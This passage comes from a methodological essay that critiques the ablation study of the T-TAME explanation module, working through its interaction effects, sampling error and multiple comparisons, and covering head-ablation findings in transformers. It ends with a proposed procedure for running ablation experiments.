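The 15% columns are less exposed to this problem, but some of the complete module's lead there may come from tuning. Ntrougkas and colleagues chose the loss settings and the number of training epochs by Average Drop and Increase in Confidence at 15%, using 2,000 validation images separate from the 2,000 test images. These settings suit the complete module at that threshold, and the paper mentions no separate tuning for the reduced versions.

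ROAD would have been a useful third measure, but Ntrougkas and colleagues left it out of the ablation because it takes much more computation. They did use it to compare T-TAME with other methods. On ResNet-50, the complete module had the best Increase in Confidence at all three thresholds, but it ranked seventh of eight methods when ROAD removed the least important pixels first. So ROAD might not rank the six versions as the table does.

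### The missing combination

Removing the skip connection on ResNet-50 raised Average Drop at 15% by 10.74 points, but removing batch normalisation as well brought it back to 79.81, only 1.23 points above the complete module. The skip connection is therefore not essential in every configuration. It might be needed only because batch normalisation removes each channel's average level, which could cause the ReLU to discard useful information that the skip connection would restore. Ntrougkas and colleagues did not test this explanation.

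Two components interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Let $M_{11}$ be the score with both, $M_{10}$ with only the skip connection, $M_{01}$ with only batch normalisation and $M_{00}$ with neither. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses the standard formula in its own ablation:

$$\Delta = M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00}$$

T-TAME's ablation has three of the four scores but lacks $M_{10}$, a skip connection without batch normalisation. For Average Drop at 15% on ResNet-50,

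$$\Delta = 78.58 - M_{10} - 89.32 + 79.81 = 69.07 - M_{10}$$

If the components did not interact, the untested version would score 69.07, which is 9.5 points better than the complete module and better than every other method in the paper's ResNet-50 comparison. So either the components interact strongly or the untested version is the best one. Either way, the published table cannot show that both components belong in the module.

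The pattern is specific to ResNet-50. The same calculation predicts a score of 73.02 for the missing version on VGG-16 and 72.87 on ViT-B/16, both very close to the complete module's. *P-TAME* kept the skip connection and batch normalisation, and its ablations varied a different part of the method.

The rows with fewer backbone layers have a different flaw, because a change in the score could come from either the lost features or a coarser map. The size of the map depends on the largest layer output the module uses. On the convolutional backbones, dropping the earliest layer shrinks the map from 28×28 to 14×14 points, and dropping two shrinks it to 7×7. On ViT-B/16, where all layers have the same resolution, the number of layers made almost no difference at 15%.

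### Which differences exceed the sampling error?

A test on 2,000 images gives slightly different results from a test on another 2,000. For Increase in Confidence, which is a simple percentage of images, the published figures are enough to estimate this error. If two versions succeed on proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ images, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

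and a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. On ResNet-50 at 15%, the proportions with and without the skip connection are 0.049 and 0.023. The standard error is 0.59 points, so a difference must exceed 1.15 points, and the actual one is 2.6. The table gives Increase in Confidence for the full map, 50% and 15%, in that order. Higher is better, and † marks a difference from the complete module that exceeds the sampling error.

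| Version | VGG-16, pooling layers | VGG-16, convolutional layers | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.00 / 22.45 / 5.60 | 51.10 / 20.90 / 4.80 | 54.00 / 27.50 / 4.90 | 38.35 / 40.40 / 9.40 |
| No skip connection | 45.25† / 20.65 / 5.15 | 58.85† / 20.90 / 3.80 | 62.65† / 18.25† / 2.30† | 38.65 / 41.65 / 9.35 |
| No skip or batch norm. | 57.90† / 24.20 / 5.15 | 56.60† / 20.75 / 4.95 | 50.25† / 25.95 / 3.95 | 36.75 / 39.75 / 8.70 |
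| Sigmoid instead of ReLU | 55.65† / 21.60 / 4.85 | 60.00† / 19.75 / 4.10 | 53.30 / 18.10† / 3.15† | 35.50 / 38.85 / 8.85 |
| Two layers | 45.45† / 23.05 / 5.75 | 45.85† / 19.55 / 4.80 | 47.05† / 25.00 / 4.25 | 37.70 / 40.00 / 9.15 |
| One layer | 42.10† / 20.80 / 4.85 | 39.65† / 17.70† / 3.80 | 43.45† / 24.25† / 3.55† | 37.60 / 40.20 / 9.40 |

With the full map, 14 of the 20 differences exceed the sampling error. At 15%, the threshold on which Ntrougkas and colleagues base their choice of design, only three do, all on ResNet-50. On ViT-B/16, no difference exceeds the sampling error at any threshold. The two scores there at 15%, 9.40% and 9.35%, differ by a single image, although Ntrougkas and colleagues write that the complete module "prevails". On VGG-16, removing the skip connection lowered the full-map score when the module took its input from pooling layers and raised it when the input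 came from the convolutional layers just before them. Both changes exceed the sampling error.

Sixty comparisons at the 5% level should produce about three false alarms even if no component mattered. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends correcting for this whenever an ablation covers several components. With the strictest common correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, the only difference at 15% that remains significant is the effect of removing the skip connection on ResNet-50.

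These calculations assume each version was tested on different images, but all of them used the same 2,000. On VGG-16 with pooling layers, the complete module succeeded on 112 images at 15% and the version without a skip connection on 103. If all 103 were among the 112, the two versions differed on only nine images, all in the complete module's favor, which would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. If they had only 52 successes in common, the complete module alone succeeded on 60 images and the other version alone on 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers could settle such cases by publishing the result for each image.

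Average Drop uses the size of each change and can therefore detect more, but its error depends on how much the images vary, which the paper does not report. The error still has an upper limit, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $m$ cannot have a variance above $m(1-m)$. If we again treat the samples as independent, any difference above about 2.8 points at 15% exceeds the sampling error. By that standard, replacing ReLU with a sigmoid did harm at 15% in all three convolutional settings, while removing the skip connection did so only on ResNet-50. The evidence for ReLU is thus more consistent than the evidence for the skip connection. The skip connection's reversal on ResNet-50 is also too large to explain by the choice of images, since the limit for the full-map difference is about 1.6 points and the actual difference is 2.11.

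None of this accounts for variation between training runs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that random initialization, data sampling and hyperparameter choice all affect results markedly. In the Atari experiments with *Free-Lunch Saliency*, the spread between runs was in one case larger than the average score. The T-TAME paper gives only one figure per version, with no measure of spread. *TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2022), an earlier paper on the same module, is not a replication, because its figures for the two convolutional backbones match T-TAME's to the last decimal and so evidently come from the same runs.

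### Switching off a head in a trained network

Ntrougkas and colleagues retrained the module for each version, so the remaining parts could adapt to what was removed. This tests whether the design can work without a component. Many studies of attention heads instead switch off a component in a trained network, which tests whether that particular network depends on it. The two methods can give different results, as they did when Vashishth and colleagues imposed uniform attention weights before or after training.

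Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed one head at a time from a trained English–French translation model by setting its output to zero. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads significantly changed translation quality when removed, and for four of those eight, removal improved it. The other 88 can't all be removed together, so heads, like the skip connection and batch normalisation, have to be tested in combination. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could take out about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance dropped sharply. Reducing the last encoder–decoder attention layer to its single best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, from 36.05.

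Other parts of a trained network may also compensate for a removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switched off one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this compensation exists before any removal. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score of an answer and a later neuron subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds, so that together they contribute 3. Switching off the head lowers the score by 3, not 5, because the neuron's output rises by 2. That rise can look like a new response to the removal, but the neuron follows the same rule before and after it.

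To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge statements true or false. Instead of deleting the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, they varied the neurons' signal $\lambda$ from its normal value (+1) through neutral (0) to its value for the opposite answer (−1). The contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

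where $\text{own}_r$ is what it contributes at the neutral point and $\gamma_r$ is its fixed response to the signal. Of 81 later components they examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the signal. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between. The experiment covers one simple task, with components chosen because they favour or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

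Setting a component to zero, to its average or to its value on another input can have different effects, and these vary with the prompt. The measured importance of a component therefore depends partly on the choice of replacement, as it does when masking parts of an image. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that replacing heads in reasoning models with their average output hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. It set the outputs to zero instead, and interprets a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

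A sharply focused attention map does not show that a head is essential, so the head still has to be tested by switching it off. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in the model's first layer had equally concentrated attention, with a normalised entropy of about 0.22 (0 means all the attention is on one position, and 1 means it is spread evenly). Switching off one head had a large effect, while switching off the other had almost none.

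All these experiments measure how much a component matters for the network's task. Like the Atari scores, they do not show whether the component makes explanations more faithful.

### A procedure

An experimenter should first write down the claim, including the measure, the threshold, the smallest difference that would matter, and whether the network may adapt to the component's removal. For T-TAME, the claim might be that removing the skip connection raises Average Drop at 15% by at least 3 points on every backbone. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) counts at least three adjustable settings in the usual faithfulness tests, so without a written claim, an experimenter could easily choose settings afterwards that give a favourable result. A component is not essential if even one version works equally well without it.

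The next step is to retrain each version several times from different random seeds, with equal tuning. If the standard deviation of scores between runs is 1 point, three runs per version can detect a difference of about 2.3 points, and five runs can detect about 1.5. Three runs would therefore be ample for the 10.74-point effect on ResNet-50, but even five could not establish the 1.23-point difference between the complete module and the version without a skip connection or batch normalisation.

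When the component is part of the network being explained, the versions should also have similar accuracy on the original task. T-TAME meets this condition automatically, but a change to a network's own attention module usually does not. The experimenter can compare versions at points in training where their accuracy matches, or at least report each version's accuracy. Otherwise, a component may seem to improve explanations only because it weakens the network. Several of the design changes that Hesse and colleagues tested did weaken the network.

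*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that removing one component at a time cannot reveal that two help only together. Testing every combination of four components takes 16 versions. The paper uses a standard selection of eight, which separates each component's own effect from the effects of pairs but does not always show which pair is responsible for an interaction. For T-TAME, the most informative addition would require only one more version per backbone, with a skip connection and no batch normalisation.

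An ablation result has to hold on several backbones and on at least one measure that does not resemble the training objective, such as ROAD or a test on a dataset with a known answer. If it holds on only one backbone, the claim should name that backbone. A difference too small to detect doesn't prove that a component is dispensable. On ViT-B/16, removing the skip connection changed Average Drop at 15% by 0.11 points, but the choice of images alone creates an uncertainty of up to 2.8 points in each direction, so the removal could still have a modest benefit or harm.
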